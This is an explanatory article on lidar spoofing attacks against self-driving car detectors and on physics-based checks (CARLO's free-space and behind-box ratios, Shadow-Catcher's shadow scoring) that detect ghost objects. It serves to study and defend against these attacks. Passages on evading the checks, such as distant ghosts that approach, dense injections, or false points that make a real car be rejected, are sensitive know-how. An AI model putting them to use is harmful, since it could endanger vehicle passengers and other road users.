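# Physics-based consistency checks for detecting spoofed lidar objects

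## How lidar sees and how a false object gets into its data

Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, is a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Nearly all robotaxi services rely on it to find the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around their vehicles. An attacker can add false measurements to the sensor's data by shining laser pulses of the right wavelength at it. With enough false measurements in the right places, the vehicle's software detects an object that does not exist. Researchers call this attack spoofing. The nonexistent object is a ghost object, or ghost.

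A physics-based consistency check is a software test for false objects. It tests whether the data around a detected object fit a solid body, which blocks light and casts a shadow. To build such a check or judge a published one, it helps to know fairly exactly what a lidar records and which parts of that record an attacker controls.

### Distance from time, position from angle

Most vehicle lidars are pulsed. The lidar fires a very short laser pulse in a known direction, and a light sensor beside the laser detects the echo from whatever the pulse hits. Because the light travels out and back, the distance is d = c·t/2, where t is the delay and c is the speed of light. Each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance, so an echo from 6 m away arrives after 40 nanoseconds. Each recorded echo is called a return and gives one point.

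A rotating lidar spins a stack of lasers set at fixed vertical angles, so the direction of a measurement depends on which laser fired and how far the stack had turned. One full turn is called a sweep. According to Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual*, all 32 lasers of that model fire once every 55.296 microseconds, however fast the stack turns. At ten turns a second, the stack moves 360° × 10 × 0.000055296, or about 0.2°, between rounds of firing. The vertical steps are less regular. Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 User's Manual* describes a 64-laser model with half its lasers 1/3° apart and the other half 1/2° apart.

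When a lidar's beams are evenly spaced in angle, the gap between neighboring points grows with distance. Two beams separated by an angle Δ (in radians) land about r·Δ apart on a surface that faces the sensor at distance r. With 0.2° steps, the gap is 2 cm at 6 m and 14 cm at 40 m. Because the beams spread both vertically and horizontally, the number of points on an object is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance.

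A solid object blocks the pulse, so a beam usually yields one return, from the nearest surface, and no information about anything behind it. But a beam widens as it travels, so it can hit the edge of one object and then another object behind it, producing two returns. The VLP-32C can report the strongest echo, the last echo, or both if the two surfaces are at least a metre apart, though recording both doubles the data rate. A pulse fired into open sky produces no echo, and the sensor stores a distance of zero for it. Software that discards these zeros loses the record of which beams returned no echo, which a check that counts beams through a region may need.

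The set of 3D points from one sweep is a point cloud. Besides its coordinates, each point normally carries an intensity, the strength of the echo. Moving between a point's coordinates and its beam takes three formulas that almost every check uses:

- distance: r = √(x² + y² + z²)
- horizontal angle: α = atan2(y, x)
- vertical angle: ω = atan2(z, √(x² + y²))

Software can also arrange the points as an image, with α across, ω down and distance as the pixel value. This image, called the front view, shows the scene as the sensor faces it. It is convenient for checks because a nearer point on the same beam has a smaller value at the same pixel.

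### From points to boxes

A detector is a neural network that turns a point cloud into labelled bounding boxes. A bounding box is a 3D box around an object, described by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes below a set threshold.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, detects obstacles from lidar points. Apollo first drops points that lie off the road. It then divides the ground within 60 m into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises each cell in eight numbers, such as the count of points and their greatest height. A neural network estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. Apollo then groups the likely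 cells, draws a box around each group, and links the boxes from sweep to sweep. Among other detectors, PointPillars groups the points into vertical columns, and PointRCNN works on the points directly.

Detectors learn from recorded drives in which people have marked the objects, and three such datasets are often used. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in 2011 with one 64-laser lidar that gives about 120,000 points a sweep. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with one 32-laser lidar. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 20-second scenes recorded with five lidars and keeps the first two returns of every pulse.

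A threshold such as "at least 200 points at 10 m" can't be carried over from one of these datasets to another, because an average nuScenes sweep has 34,000 points and an average Waymo sweep has 177,000. Published sensor specifications can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues list an angular resolution of 0.09° for KITTI's lidar, but they also report 1.3 million points a second, which over ten sweeps and 64 lasers is about one point every 0.18°. The 0.18° figure is therefore the better starting point for predicting point counts in KITTI.

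### Placing a false point

The light sensor in a lidar responds to any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives during its detection window. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes injected pulses of this kind as indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The lidar calculates a distance for them using d = c·t/2, as it would for an echo. A false pulse has to arrive 40 nanoseconds after the lidar fires to produce a point 6 m away, and each nanosecond of error shifts the point by 15 cm.

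The attacker has much less freedom over direction. The lidar assigns every return to the direction in which it has just fired, so a false point always lies on one of the lidar's beams, and the attacker can choose only which shots to answer. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, express this as p′ = p + δ·p/‖p‖, where p is the position the attacker wants, p′ is the position the lidar records, and δ is an error in metres along the beam, with the sensor at the origin. On a VLP-16, a 16-laser Velodyne model, they measured errors of about 10 cm for single points and about 35 cm for the ghost as a whole from one sweep to the next. The ghost therefore jitters only towards and away from the car.

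Timing also limits how close to the lidar a false object can appear. The earliest attacks relayed the lidar's own pulse back to it. A relayed pulse cannot return sooner than an echo from the attacker's position would, so the false points always appeared beyond the attacker. To place them nearer, the attacker has to predict the lidar's next shots. This is possible when the lidar fires in a fixed rhythm, but many newer lidars vary their firing times at random or give their pulses a recognisable pattern. Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven lidars and could draw a shape of their choosing only on the VLP-16. An attacker who can place each point at will is thus realistic only against some sensors.

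If the lidar keeps only the strongest echo from each beam, a bright false pulse replaces the real return. The data then contain a point on the false object instead of one on the road or wall behind it. A lidar that records two returns per beam may keep both the false return and the real one.

An attacker's point budget is the number of false points they can place in one sweep. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) set the budget that the first defences assumed, which is at most 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10°. The attacker stands at the roadside or rides in another vehicle, and tries to make a ghost vehicle appear 5 to 8 m ahead of the victim. A ghost at that range makes a fast-moving car brake hard, which can injure its passengers, and a car waiting at a traffic light may never set off. This attacker has no knowledge of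 the detector. To test defences, including their own check, CARLO, Sun and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker with full access to the detector and the rest of the perception software.

The figure of 200 points is the most their equipment could inject into a VLP-16's data, not a physical limit. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000.

### Why a detector accepts a ghost that is far too sparse

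In the KITTI dataset, a real car 5 to 8 m ahead has about 2,000 points and spans about 15°. At 0.18° per column, 15° is about 83 columns, and the back of a car at 6 m fills perhaps 25 to 30 of the lidar's 64 rows, which gives roughly 2,100 to 2,500 points. An attacker who can inject only 200 points across 10° cannot reproduce that car's point pattern.

Cao and colleagues faced this limit in 2019. They could cover only 8°, and when they injected walls and other simple shapes, Apollo reported no obstacle. They then used full knowledge of Apollo's network to search for point positions that would fool it. Ordinary optimisation succeeded in 30% of attempts on average, and a version that also sampled many placements of the points succeeded in about 75%. As few as 60 points were enough. However, when Sun and colleagues optimised 20 patterns against a later version of Apollo, none of them fooled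 either of two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN.

This did not explain why a detector would mistake 60 points for a car. Sun and colleagues observed that many real cars have few points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. A useful detector has to find these cars, so it might also detect a car when the same few points appear where a real car could not produce them.

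They tested the idea on Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN. From KITTI they picked 100 point clouds at random, each with a partly hidden car, and recorded the confidence score s that each detector gave the car. They then moved the car's points to a spot 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor, with nothing in between, and recorded the new score s′. The move is a rotation by an angle θ about the sensor followed by a slide of length τ along the new line of sight:

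x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ cos(θ + α)

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ + τ sin(θ + α)

Here α is the original bearing; height and intensity stay as they were. All three detectors still reported all 100 cars. The relative change in score, |s′ − s|/s, stayed below 10% for 99.5% of them. A second run used 100 cars from more than 30 m away, and again every detector found every car, with 99.5% of the scores changing by less than 7.5%. (No whole number of cars out of 100, or of car-and-detector pairs out of 300, comes to 99.5%, so the figure is best read as "nearly all".)

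The run with distant cars gave the more striking result. A real car at 6 m would have (40/6)², or about 44, times as many points as a false one made by moving the points of a car at 40 m to 6 m, but the detectors' scores barely reflected this difference.

Sun and colleagues trace the two results to different features of detector design. When a car is partly hidden, the network has to infer a full-size box from the visible part. The vehicle hiding it may be several metres away in 3D space, and the convolutional layers in these networks respond mainly to local patterns. The network therefore learns to infer the box from the fragment alone, and it still detects a car when there is no vehicle hiding the rest. The result for distant cars comes from designing detectors to recognise a car wherever it stands. Apollo 5.0 has no input for location, and PointRCNN measures positions from the centre of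 each candidate box.

Distance is probably not the whole explanation. The Apollo version that Cao and colleagues attacked did feed the distance and direction of every cell to its network, and 60 points still fooled it. They found those points through a search with full access to the network, so the cases are not quite alike, but giving a detector the distance evidently does not ensure that it uses it. In another result that points the same way, Sun and colleagues attacked copies of PointPillars and PointRCNN saved at successive stages of training and found that the ghosts succeeded more often as the detectors became more accurate.

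Points moved in this way no longer lie on the lidar's beams, so to turn the relocation result into an attack, Sun and colleagues shifted each point to the nearest beam and dropped points that exceeded the attacker's limits. They prepared 100 ghosts from real, partly hidden KITTI cars and another 100 from a computer model of a car, with up to 200 points each, and inserted them digitally into about 15,000 KITTI point clouds. The attack success rate was the share of point clouds in which the detector reported a vehicle at the target spot with a score above its default threshold. The rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors for ghosts with more than 60 points, and levelled off at around 85% above 80 points. One ghost that all three detectors reported as a vehicle had 38 points and was under 5° wide.

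These rates come from simulated injection. *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, the project's website, reports a laboratory demonstration on a VLP-16 that was limited to two ghosts because the equipment could place points only to within about 10 cm. Simulated errors of that size lowered the success rate to around 70%, which is still more than enough for an attacker.

The budget of 200 points came from a 16-laser lidar, while the figure of 2,000 came from a 64-laser one. On a VLP-16, whose lasers sit 2° apart, the back of a car at 6 m would span only about six rows and return perhaps 450 points. A 200-point ghost would still have too few points, but by a factor of about two instead of ten. When a check performs well on KITTI, part of its margin may come from this sensor mismatch.

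The weakness is not limited to the detectors of 2020. Sato and colleagues took the points of a complete car at close range, removed some at random, and ran five detector designs on the rest. Cutting the car to 100 points lowered the attack success rate by only 3% on average. Versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and on Lyft, another driving dataset, still detected the car at 10 points. The study used a generous criterion, counting any overlap between a reported box and the true position as a success, but a planner may well brake for a badly placed box too.

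The detector therefore accepts a false object with few points, even though the object breaks rules that separate software can test. A solid object stops the beams that reach it, so beams that pass through its bounding box should produce few returns from beyond the box. It also casts a shadow, a region behind it that the lidar cannot reach and that should contain almost no points. The number of returns from the object should be consistent with its size and distance. A solid object also persists from one sweep to the next, so a car 6 m ahead should have been nearby a tenth of a second earlier.

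## Checking whether beams pass through the object

When a ghost car has only 60 points, nearly all the lidar's beams pass through the space where the car should be. They hit the road or objects farther ahead, and their returns appear in the same point cloud as the ghost. CARLO (occlusion-aware hierarchy anomaly detection), a check that Sun and colleagues published with their attack, counts these returns. It needs only the point cloud, the beam directions and the detector's boxes, so a builder can add it after any detector without retraining.

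CARLO relies on two kinds of occlusion, the blocking of beams by something solid. In inter-occlusion, one object hides part of another, and the nearer object's returns lie between the hidden object and the sensor. In intra-occlusion, an object's near surface stops the beams and hides its interior. The relocated cars violate these patterns because a half-hidden car appears without the vehicle that hid it, and a distant car's points are too far apart at 6 m to form a surface.

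Sun and colleagues measure these violations with two ratios, f and g. Both concern the frustum of a box, which is the wedge of space covered by the beams that would hit the box. The frustum starts at the sensor and extends beyond the box.

### How much of the box is empty

Free space is space that a beam crossed before its return, and which therefore holds nothing solid. The ratio f is the share of the box that is free space. CARLO computes it in four steps:

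1. Find every beam whose direction meets the box, and look up its return.
2. Divide the frustum into cubic cells 0.25 m on a side and mark them all as occluded.
3. Follow each beam in a straight line from the sensor to its return, and mark every cell on the way as free. Sun and colleagues use a 3D version of Bresenham's algorithm, a routine from computer graphics that picks out the grid squares along a line.
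4. Count the cells in the box and take the ratio:

f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

A box 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall holds about 700 cells. If a real car fills it, the beams stop at the bodywork. The outermost cells, those above the bonnet and some behind the windows are free, but most of the box is occluded, so f, the fraction of free cells, is low. If a van hides the car, the beams stop at the van and f is also low.

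An attacker has trouble keeping f low because a single beam is enough to mark a cell as free. At 7 m, KITTI's lidar sends roughly 55 beams through each cell (about 11 columns by five rows), and the attacker has to stop all of them to keep that cell occluded. Sixty points packed tightly together could occlude one line of cells from the front of the box to the back, but if they were scattered over the outline of a car, they would occlude almost nothing.

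Sun and colleagues computed f for genuine cars in KITTI's training data and for 600 ghosts that they rendered from a computer model of a car. The two sets of values did not overlap, even when the boxes had errors of the size that detectors make, with the detected box and the true one sharing 70% of their combined volume.

Anyone implementing this check must decide how to treat beams that produce no return. Such a beam may have passed through a spoofed object into open sky, so counting its path as free space adds evidence of spoofing. But black paint and glass can also prevent a return, so the same rule could make a real black car look partly empty. CARLO traces each beam to its hit point, which implies leaving these beams out. This makes real cars less likely to be flagged as spoofed, but it also makes a spoofed object harder to detect when only sky is behind it.

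The cell size also makes f reliable only at short range. The upper lasers of KITTI's lidar are 1/3° apart, so their rows of beams are 25 cm apart at 43 m. Farther out, some cells lie between two rows and keep their starting label of "occluded" even in empty air, which makes f too low for a ghost.

### How many beams come out behind the box

Tracing beams through cells took Sun and colleagues about 100 ms per box in C++ on a desktop processor. A lidar sweep usually takes no longer than that, and a busy street has many boxes. The ratio g is a cheaper substitute. It skips the cells and sorts the frustum's points by whether they lie in front of the box, inside it or behind it:

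g = points behind / (points in front + points inside + points behind)

This took about 5 ms per box in Python on a graphics card.

Suppose the back of a car is 7 m from a lidar mounted 1.7 m above the road with KITTI's beam spacing, and the car's box is the size given above. About 2,400 beams (80 columns by 30 rows) meet the box. The counts below are illustrative, but the 2,050 points on the genuine car are close to the average of 2,040 that *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports for KITTI cars 5 to 10 m away.

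| Case | In front | Inside | Behind | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine car in full view | 0 | 2,050 | 150 | 0.07 |
| Genuine car mostly hidden by a van | 2,250 | 60 | 40 | 0.02 |
| Ghost of 60 points, road beneath it counted as behind | 0 | 60 | 2,340 | 0.98 |
| Same ghost, road beneath it counted as inside | 0 | 860 | 1,540 | 0.64 |

For the car in full view, the 150 points behind it come from beams that went through the windows, under the chassis or past a rounded corner, and another 200 beams return nothing. The hidden car and the ghost both have 60 points in the box, but the hidden car's scan also has 2,250 returns from the van, which account for the beams that never reached the car.

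Adding points lowers g in proportion to their number. If the attacker adds the maximum of 200 points, the ghost's g falls only from 0.98 to 0.92.

### Road points and badly fitted boxes

The last two rows of the table describe the same ghost, and the difference between them causes a practical problem. About ten of the 30 rows of beams slope so steeply that they reach the road between 7 and 11 m, directly beneath the ghost, and their returns lie at the bottom of the box. If the detector draws the box a few centimetres too low, 800 road points count as part of the car.

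Sun and colleagues found that g separated genuine cars from spoofed ones when the boxes were exact. Once they allowed for detector errors, the distributions of g for the two groups overlapped, and they traced the overlap to points on the ground.

Deleting all road points beforehand, as some detectors do, would also remove most of the evidence of a ghost, because most beams that pass through a ghost hit the road farther away. A builder could instead treat any return at road height beneath the box as a beam that passed through, but this risks miscounting beams that pass under a real car.

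Errors in the width of the box have the opposite effect on g. If the detector draws the genuine car's box 30 cm too wide, about 14 more columns of beams meet the box but miss the car. Most of these beams land beyond the box, which raises g from 0.07 to about 0.2. Box errors also affect the ratio f. A box that extends below the road surface contains cells that no beam can reach, so a ghost in that box looks more solid than it should.

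### Using g first and f second

CARLO runs the fast ratio on every box and the slow one only where the fast one is inconclusive. Let a′ be the lowest g among the ghosts in the training data and b′ the highest g among the genuine cars. Because the distributions overlap, a′ is smaller than b′, and a box with g between them could be either. The rule, with ε as a small margin, is:

- If g < a′ − ε, accept the box as a real vehicle.
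- If g > b′ + ε, reject it as a ghost.
- Otherwise compute f. Accept the box if f < (a + b)/2 and reject it if not.

Here a is the lowest f among the ghosts and b is the highest f among the genuine cars. The two groups' ranges of f do not overlap, so the threshold can be halfway between a and b.

The combined check took 8.5 ms per vehicle on average. If g takes 5 ms every time and f adds another 100 ms when needed, about 3.5% of boxes went on to the second stage. Those boxes would take 105 ms each, so a sweep with ten of them would take about a second on the same processor, unless the software traced them in parallel.

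Others have not reproduced these speeds. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) timed f and g separately. The detector took 2.46 seconds per point cloud with f and 0.50 with g, against 0.06 alone. Hau and colleagues counted about five labelled objects per scene in a sample of 120 KITTI scenes, so f adds nearly half a second per object and g adds about 90 ms. Code quality could account for much of the difference, but a builder should measure the running time before relying on the 8.5 ms figure.

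### Results on KITTI

Sun and colleagues tested CARLO on the ghosts from their attack experiments. Averaged over ghost sizes, CARLO cut the attack success rate from around 80% to about 5.5%, and their retrained detector, sequential view fusion, cut it to 2.3%. For ghosts at the full budget, CARLO cut the rate from more than 95% to below 9.5%. The 95% seems inconsistent with the plateau of around 85% in their attack tests, but the drop is large from either figure.

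The ghosts that survived did so because the detector had drawn boxes that fitted the false points badly, which moved f and g into the range of genuine cars. Sun and colleagues argue that attackers can't exploit these errors because they occur at random. That is only partly reassuring, since an attacker who can try again on every sweep doesn't need to know which attempt will work.

CARLO rejected about 95% of the ghosts the detectors had reported (its recall). Its precision was at least 99.5%, so at most one in 200 of the boxes it rejected was a real vehicle. Sun and colleagues checked these mistakes by hand and found that all were cars at least 40 m away, too far to affect the vehicle's immediate driving. Such errors are more likely with distant cars because they return few points. Hau and colleagues counted an average of 51 points on KITTI cars 40 to 45 m away, so a couple of dozen beams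 passing the edges of such a car can change g a great deal.

CARLO's precision of 99.5% depends on how many ghosts the test contained, and this test put them in every point cloud. In ordinary driving, with almost no ghosts, nearly every box that CARLO rejects would be real, so the figure does not imply a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The detectors' overall accuracy is more useful evidence. On KITTI's middle difficulty level, PointPillars had an average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100, of 76.87 on clean data and 56.69 under attack. With CARLO added, it scored 78.60. This was higher than the clean score because CARLO also removed some of the detector's own mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a car.

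Xiao and colleagues measured how much rejecting boxes reduces detection accuracy on clean KITTI data, using one fixed threshold for each ratio. Rejecting every box with f above 0.6 lowered PointPillars' average precision on cars by 4.4 points, while a threshold of 0.7 lowered it by 0.3. The corresponding losses for g were 2.5 and 0.8 points. Accuracy therefore falls only slightly if the threshold is well placed, but a lot if it is slightly too strict.

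Their results for f need some care, because they describe it as the share of cells that contain points, whereas Sun and colleagues count the cells that beams cross. These quantities differ because a cell can contain no points without any beam crossing it, as is the case for most cells inside a real car. If the code follows the description, the experiment does little to test the original f.

### Attackers who know the rule

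Sun and colleagues also tried to defeat their own check, starting with the optimised attack by Cao and colleagues. Adding CARLO cut the attack's success rate against Apollo 5.0 from more than 95% to below 5%. The fake objects from this attack were easier to detect than the relocated cars because the optimisation tended to lift the points slightly off the road, leaving them isolated.

That attack took no account of CARLO, so they designed another that did. With 200 points, they reasoned, an attacker can't do much about the amount of free space, but the detector decides how large the box is. A ghost that makes the detector draw a smaller box might have a lower f. They therefore searched for the placement that minimised

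L + λ·V

where L is the loss that Cao and colleagues used to make Apollo report a vehicle, V is the volume of the resulting box, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The attack failed. Sun and colleagues put this down to the way it moved the ghost, since turning and sliding all the points together barely changes the size of the box.

Shrinking a box lowers f only if the part cut away is emptier than the rest, and even then not by much. If 600 of a box's 700 cells are free, f is 0.86. Cutting away 300 free cells, nearly half the box, leaves 300 free cells out of 400, so f is still 0.75.

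The search also varied only the bearing and distance of the whole ghost, not the positions of individual points, and the function it minimised included neither f nor g. An attacker with full knowledge of CARLO would target those two values directly. The attack's failure therefore shows that one rather indirect method does not work, which is weak support for the claim of "high resilience to adaptive attacks".

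Most importantly, the test never raised the point budget. Both ratios measure how many beams the ghost does not block, so the obvious way to beat them is to add points that block more beams. Sun and colleagues accept that a ghost of around 1,500 points could match a real vehicle, and they suggest the car should brake for it. On their project website, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, they wrote in 2020 that injections on that scale were impractical for the near future. Three years later, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points, so any current evaluation of CARLO has to include dense ghosts.

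### Ghosts and real cars farther away

Even 200 points are enough to cover the ghost if it is farther away. At 30 m, the back of a car spans about 19 columns and eight or nine rows of KITTI's lidar, or roughly 160 beams, so an attacker with 200 points can fake a return for every beam.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found this weakness after rebuilding CARLO from its published description. At 5 to 8 m, their version cut the attack success rate sharply, as the original had. Against 200-point ghosts at 30 m, it did about as well as random guessing, and the attack succeeded nearly as often as with no defence. They point out that a ghost could first appear at 40 m and then approach. By the time it came within CARLO's effective range, the vehicle's software would have been tracking it for many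 sweeps, and the vehicle might already have started to brake.

An attacker can also exploit these ratios to hide a real car, because false points behind the car raise its g and CARLO may then reject it as a ghost. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated this by scattering 200 points at random behind real cars, and CARLO rejected more than 40% of the cars at 50 m. The simulation may overstate what an attacker can do, because only about 60 beams meet a car's box at that distance and many lidars keep one return per beam. But the attacker doesn't need 200 points. KITTI cars at 45 to 50 m average 36 points, so if bright false pulses replaced 20 of those returns with points farther away, g would exceed one half.

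Wrongly rejecting a real car is worse than the problem CARLO was built to solve. A spoofed object makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, whereas rejecting a real car removes it from the vehicle's detected objects. Keeping suspicious boxes and only lowering the software's confidence in them would limit the harm.

CARLO has done poorly on sparser data too. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, found it little better than chance on nuScenes.

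### Pedestrians

Sun and colleagues developed and tested CARLO on cars. Pedestrians and cyclists make up more than 30% of the objects on the road in KITTI, and they are easier to fake than cars. Pedestrians average 206 points over all distances, about as many as the attacker can spoof. Hau and colleagues tested their own version of CARLO on pedestrians, and both ratios performed poorly.

Hau and colleagues compared g for real KITTI pedestrians with g for 200 false ones placed 6 m ahead of the car. The two distributions overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. They attribute this to the small number of points in a small object's frustum, which gives stray measurements a large effect on the ratio. The shape of the box probably matters too, because a person fills a box much less completely than a car does, and beams pass beside the head and between the legs. At 7.5 m, a box 0.6 m wide and 1.75 m tall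 meets around 875 beams, while real pedestrians 5 to 10 m away average 455 points. If roughly half the beams miss the person, g will be near 0.5 for a real pedestrian.

Hau and colleagues measured f after placing the points of 60 real pedestrians 6 m in front of the car. They repeated this with each pedestrian thinned to 60 points. The detector Point-GNN still reported every thinned version as a pedestrian. For most of the pedestrians, both full and thinned, f was 0, the value a completely solid object should have under CARLO.

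The full versions represent genuine pedestrians imperfectly because they kept the number of points they had at their original distance. Many were therefore already too sparse for 6 m. This weakens the comparison, but a ghost with an f of 0 still passes the check, whatever the genuine values are.

The zeros are surprising because more than 1,000 beams meet a pedestrian's box at 6 m, and 60 points stop only a few of them. Under the procedure that Sun and colleagues describe, the rest should mark most of the box as free. Hau and colleagues say that the points take up most of the small box. With 0.25 m cells, the box has only about 50 cells, so this could happen if their code treats every cell that contains a point as occupied, even when other beams cross it. Smaller cells might therefore recover some of the signal and are worth trying before giving up on f for pedestrians.

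Given the ratios Hau and colleagues measured, the two-stage rule helps the attacker. If a false pedestrian's g is high enough for immediate rejection, just a few more points inside the frustum are enough to lower it into the uncertain range. CARLO then computes f, gets 0 and accepts the false pedestrian as real.

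## Checking the shadow behind the object

CARLO's ratio g, which counts every return behind a box, does a poor job of telling real pedestrians from false ones. Hau and colleagues designed Shadow-Catcher to work on small objects as well as cars. Like CARLO, it relies on the fact that solid objects block lidar beams, but it checks for the effect on the road. A real object leaves a shadow region, a patch of road behind it with almost no points, whereas the lidar still records the road behind a ghost.

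Like CARLO, Shadow-Catcher runs after the detector and needs only its bounding boxes and the point cloud. It computes the region where each object's shadow should fall and scores the points inside it. If the score is high, a small classifier labels the object as either a ghost or a real object whose shadow an attacker has tampered with.

### How often real objects have shadows

Hau and colleagues tested whether shadows are regular enough to use by viewing 120 random KITTI scenes from above and marking the empty region behind each labelled object by hand. They found a shadow for 597 of the 607 objects (98.3%), including 439 of the 444 cars and 41 of the 45 pedestrians.

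The ten exceptions resulted from the objects' positions. When a person stands directly in front of a vehicle, for example, the two share one empty region that can't be divided between them. Similar problems make many of the other shadows hard for software to outline. The shadows of parked cars run together, and a distant object has so few road points around it that its shadow has no clear edge. Widening beams also leave stray points inside real shadows, mostly near the sides. So although the 597 shadows exist, a program still has to find them and tolerate some points in them.

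Shadows can also reveal real objects that an attacker has hidden from the detector. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) searched for empty regions first and matched 98.4% of nearby labelled objects to an empty region, but this took 36.5 seconds per scene.

### Drawing the region

Shadow-Catcher uses a top-down view of the scene, with the lidar at the origin. For each corner (x, y) of a box, it computes the gradient y/x of the line from the lidar to that corner. The lines with the smallest and largest gradients form the sides of the shadow.

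The length of the shadow depends on the beam that just clears the top of the object. Let H be the height of the lidar, h the height of the object and d the distance to its far side. The beam drops by H − h over the distance d, and it has to drop by a further h to reach the road. By similar triangles, the shadow's length is

l = d·h / (H − h)

KITTI's lidar is 1.73 m above the road. An object 1.1 m tall and 8 m away casts a shadow 8 × 1.1 / (1.73 − 1.1) ≈ 14 m long, so the shadow ends about 22 m from the lidar.

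The formula soon becomes unstable as objects get taller. *GhostBuster* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, lists an average height of 1.54 m for the cars in its timing tests and 1.78 m for the pedestrians. A 1.54 m car at 8 m has a shadow 65 m long, but the formula gives 91 m if the detector draws the box 5 cm too tall. The average pedestrian is taller than the sensor, so the beam over the person's head never comes down to the road, and the formula gives a negative length. A builder therefore needs to cap the shadow length, and the cap will apply to most pedestrians. A sensible cap is the distance at which the road returns too few points to be informative.

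Hau and colleagues' pseudocode in *GhostBuster* needs some corrections before use. It sets both extreme gradients to zero at the start, so for an object entirely to the left or right of the vehicle, one side of the shadow points straight ahead instead of along the object's edge. It also starts the shadow region at the two corners with the extreme gradients. For a car straight ahead, these are the near corners, so the region includes the ground under the car, where the tyres produce lidar points. Starting the region at the far side of the bounding box avoids this. Using the bearing atan2(y, x) instead of the gradient makes the method also work beside and behind the vehicle.

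Hau and colleagues compared the computed shadow regions with 597 they had drawn by hand. The median overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.76 overall and 0.63 for pedestrians. Much of the mismatch occurs because a box is larger than the object in it, so the computed shadow is too large and includes some road that the lidar's beams reach.

### Why only the lowest 20 centimetres count

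A region drawn on the ground has no height, so the result of the check depends heavily on which points above the region the software counts. Suppose a wall stands 5 m behind the object in the example. The beam that just clears the top of the object is still 0.71 m above the road when it reaches the wall, so the lidar detects the wall from that height up. If the software flattens all points onto the ground, the wall's points fall in the middle of the shadow, and the real object looks like a ghost.

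Hau and colleagues tried flattening and two alternatives. One counted only points below the beam that clears the object, which is the true boundary of the shadow. The other counted points in a slab of uniform thickness above the road, and they tested thicknesses from 0.1 to 0.6 m. The slab worked best, although it ignores most of the shadow's volume. A ghost differs from a real object in having returns from the road behind it, and these all lie near the ground. Branches, signs and stray reflections mostly lie higher. The true boundary also depends on the height of the box. If the box in the example is 10 cm too tall, the boundary at the wall rises by 16 cm and the count includes a strip of the wall.

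A thickness of 0.2 m gave the best results, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for cars, 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cyclists. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen ghost scores higher than a randomly chosen real object, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hau and colleagues had chosen 0.3 m in *GhostBuster*, so the best value depends on the test data and a builder will probably need to set it again.

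A thin slab also requires the software to know the road's height. If the road ahead rises at 2% relative to the road under the vehicle, it is 0.16 m higher at 8 m and 0.44 m higher at 22 m. A slab measured from a flat plane would miss most of the road behind a ghost, and the ghost would pass the check. The software should estimate the road's height locally and measure the slab from that.

### Scoring the points by where they lie

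Because real shadows contain stray points, Shadow-Catcher can't simply require an empty region. It gives each point a weight that is highest just behind the object on the shadow's centre line and falls towards the far end and the sides, where stray points and drawing errors are common. For a point at distances x_start and x_end from the two ends of the region, x_mid from the centre line and x_bound from the nearer side, the weights are

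w_start = exp[(ln 0.5 / α) · x_start / (x_start + x_end)]

w_mid = exp[(ln 0.5 / α) · x_mid / (x_mid + x_bound)]

Each fraction runs from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets how fast the weight falls: it is the fraction at which the weight reaches one half. The lowest weight a point can have on either axis is

w_min = exp(ln 0.5 / α)

and for T points the anomaly score is

score = [Σ(w_start · w_mid) − T·w_min²] / [T·(1 − w_min²)]

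The subtraction and division rescale the result to a score from 0 to 1. Shadow-Catcher accepts the object as real if the score is below 0.2.

This example uses an α of 0.5, chosen for illustration, and a shadow that contains a single point, halfway along its length and halfway from the centre line to one side. Both fractions are 0.5, so both weights are 0.5 and their product is 0.25. The minimum weight w_min is 0.25, and its square is 0.0625. The score is (0.25 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.2, which is exactly the threshold. In the 14 m shadow of the earlier example, the point would be 7 m behind the object.

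The table below extends the example to other cases. Every case uses an object 1.6 m wide and a lidar with KITTI's beam spacing, so roughly 1,200 beams (19 rows of about 63) would reach the road inside the region if nothing blocked them.

| What the region contains | Score with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| One point on the centre line, just behind the object | 1.00 |
| One point halfway along both axes | 0.20 |
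| Real object, box drawn 30 cm too wide | 0.12 |
| Real object, box drawn half a metre to one side | just under 0.20 |
| Ghost that blocks no beams, on open road | 0.29 |

When the box is too wide, more than 200 road points fall inside the region, but the weighting keeps the score low because the points lie along the region's sides. A sideways error of half a metre uses up the whole margin.

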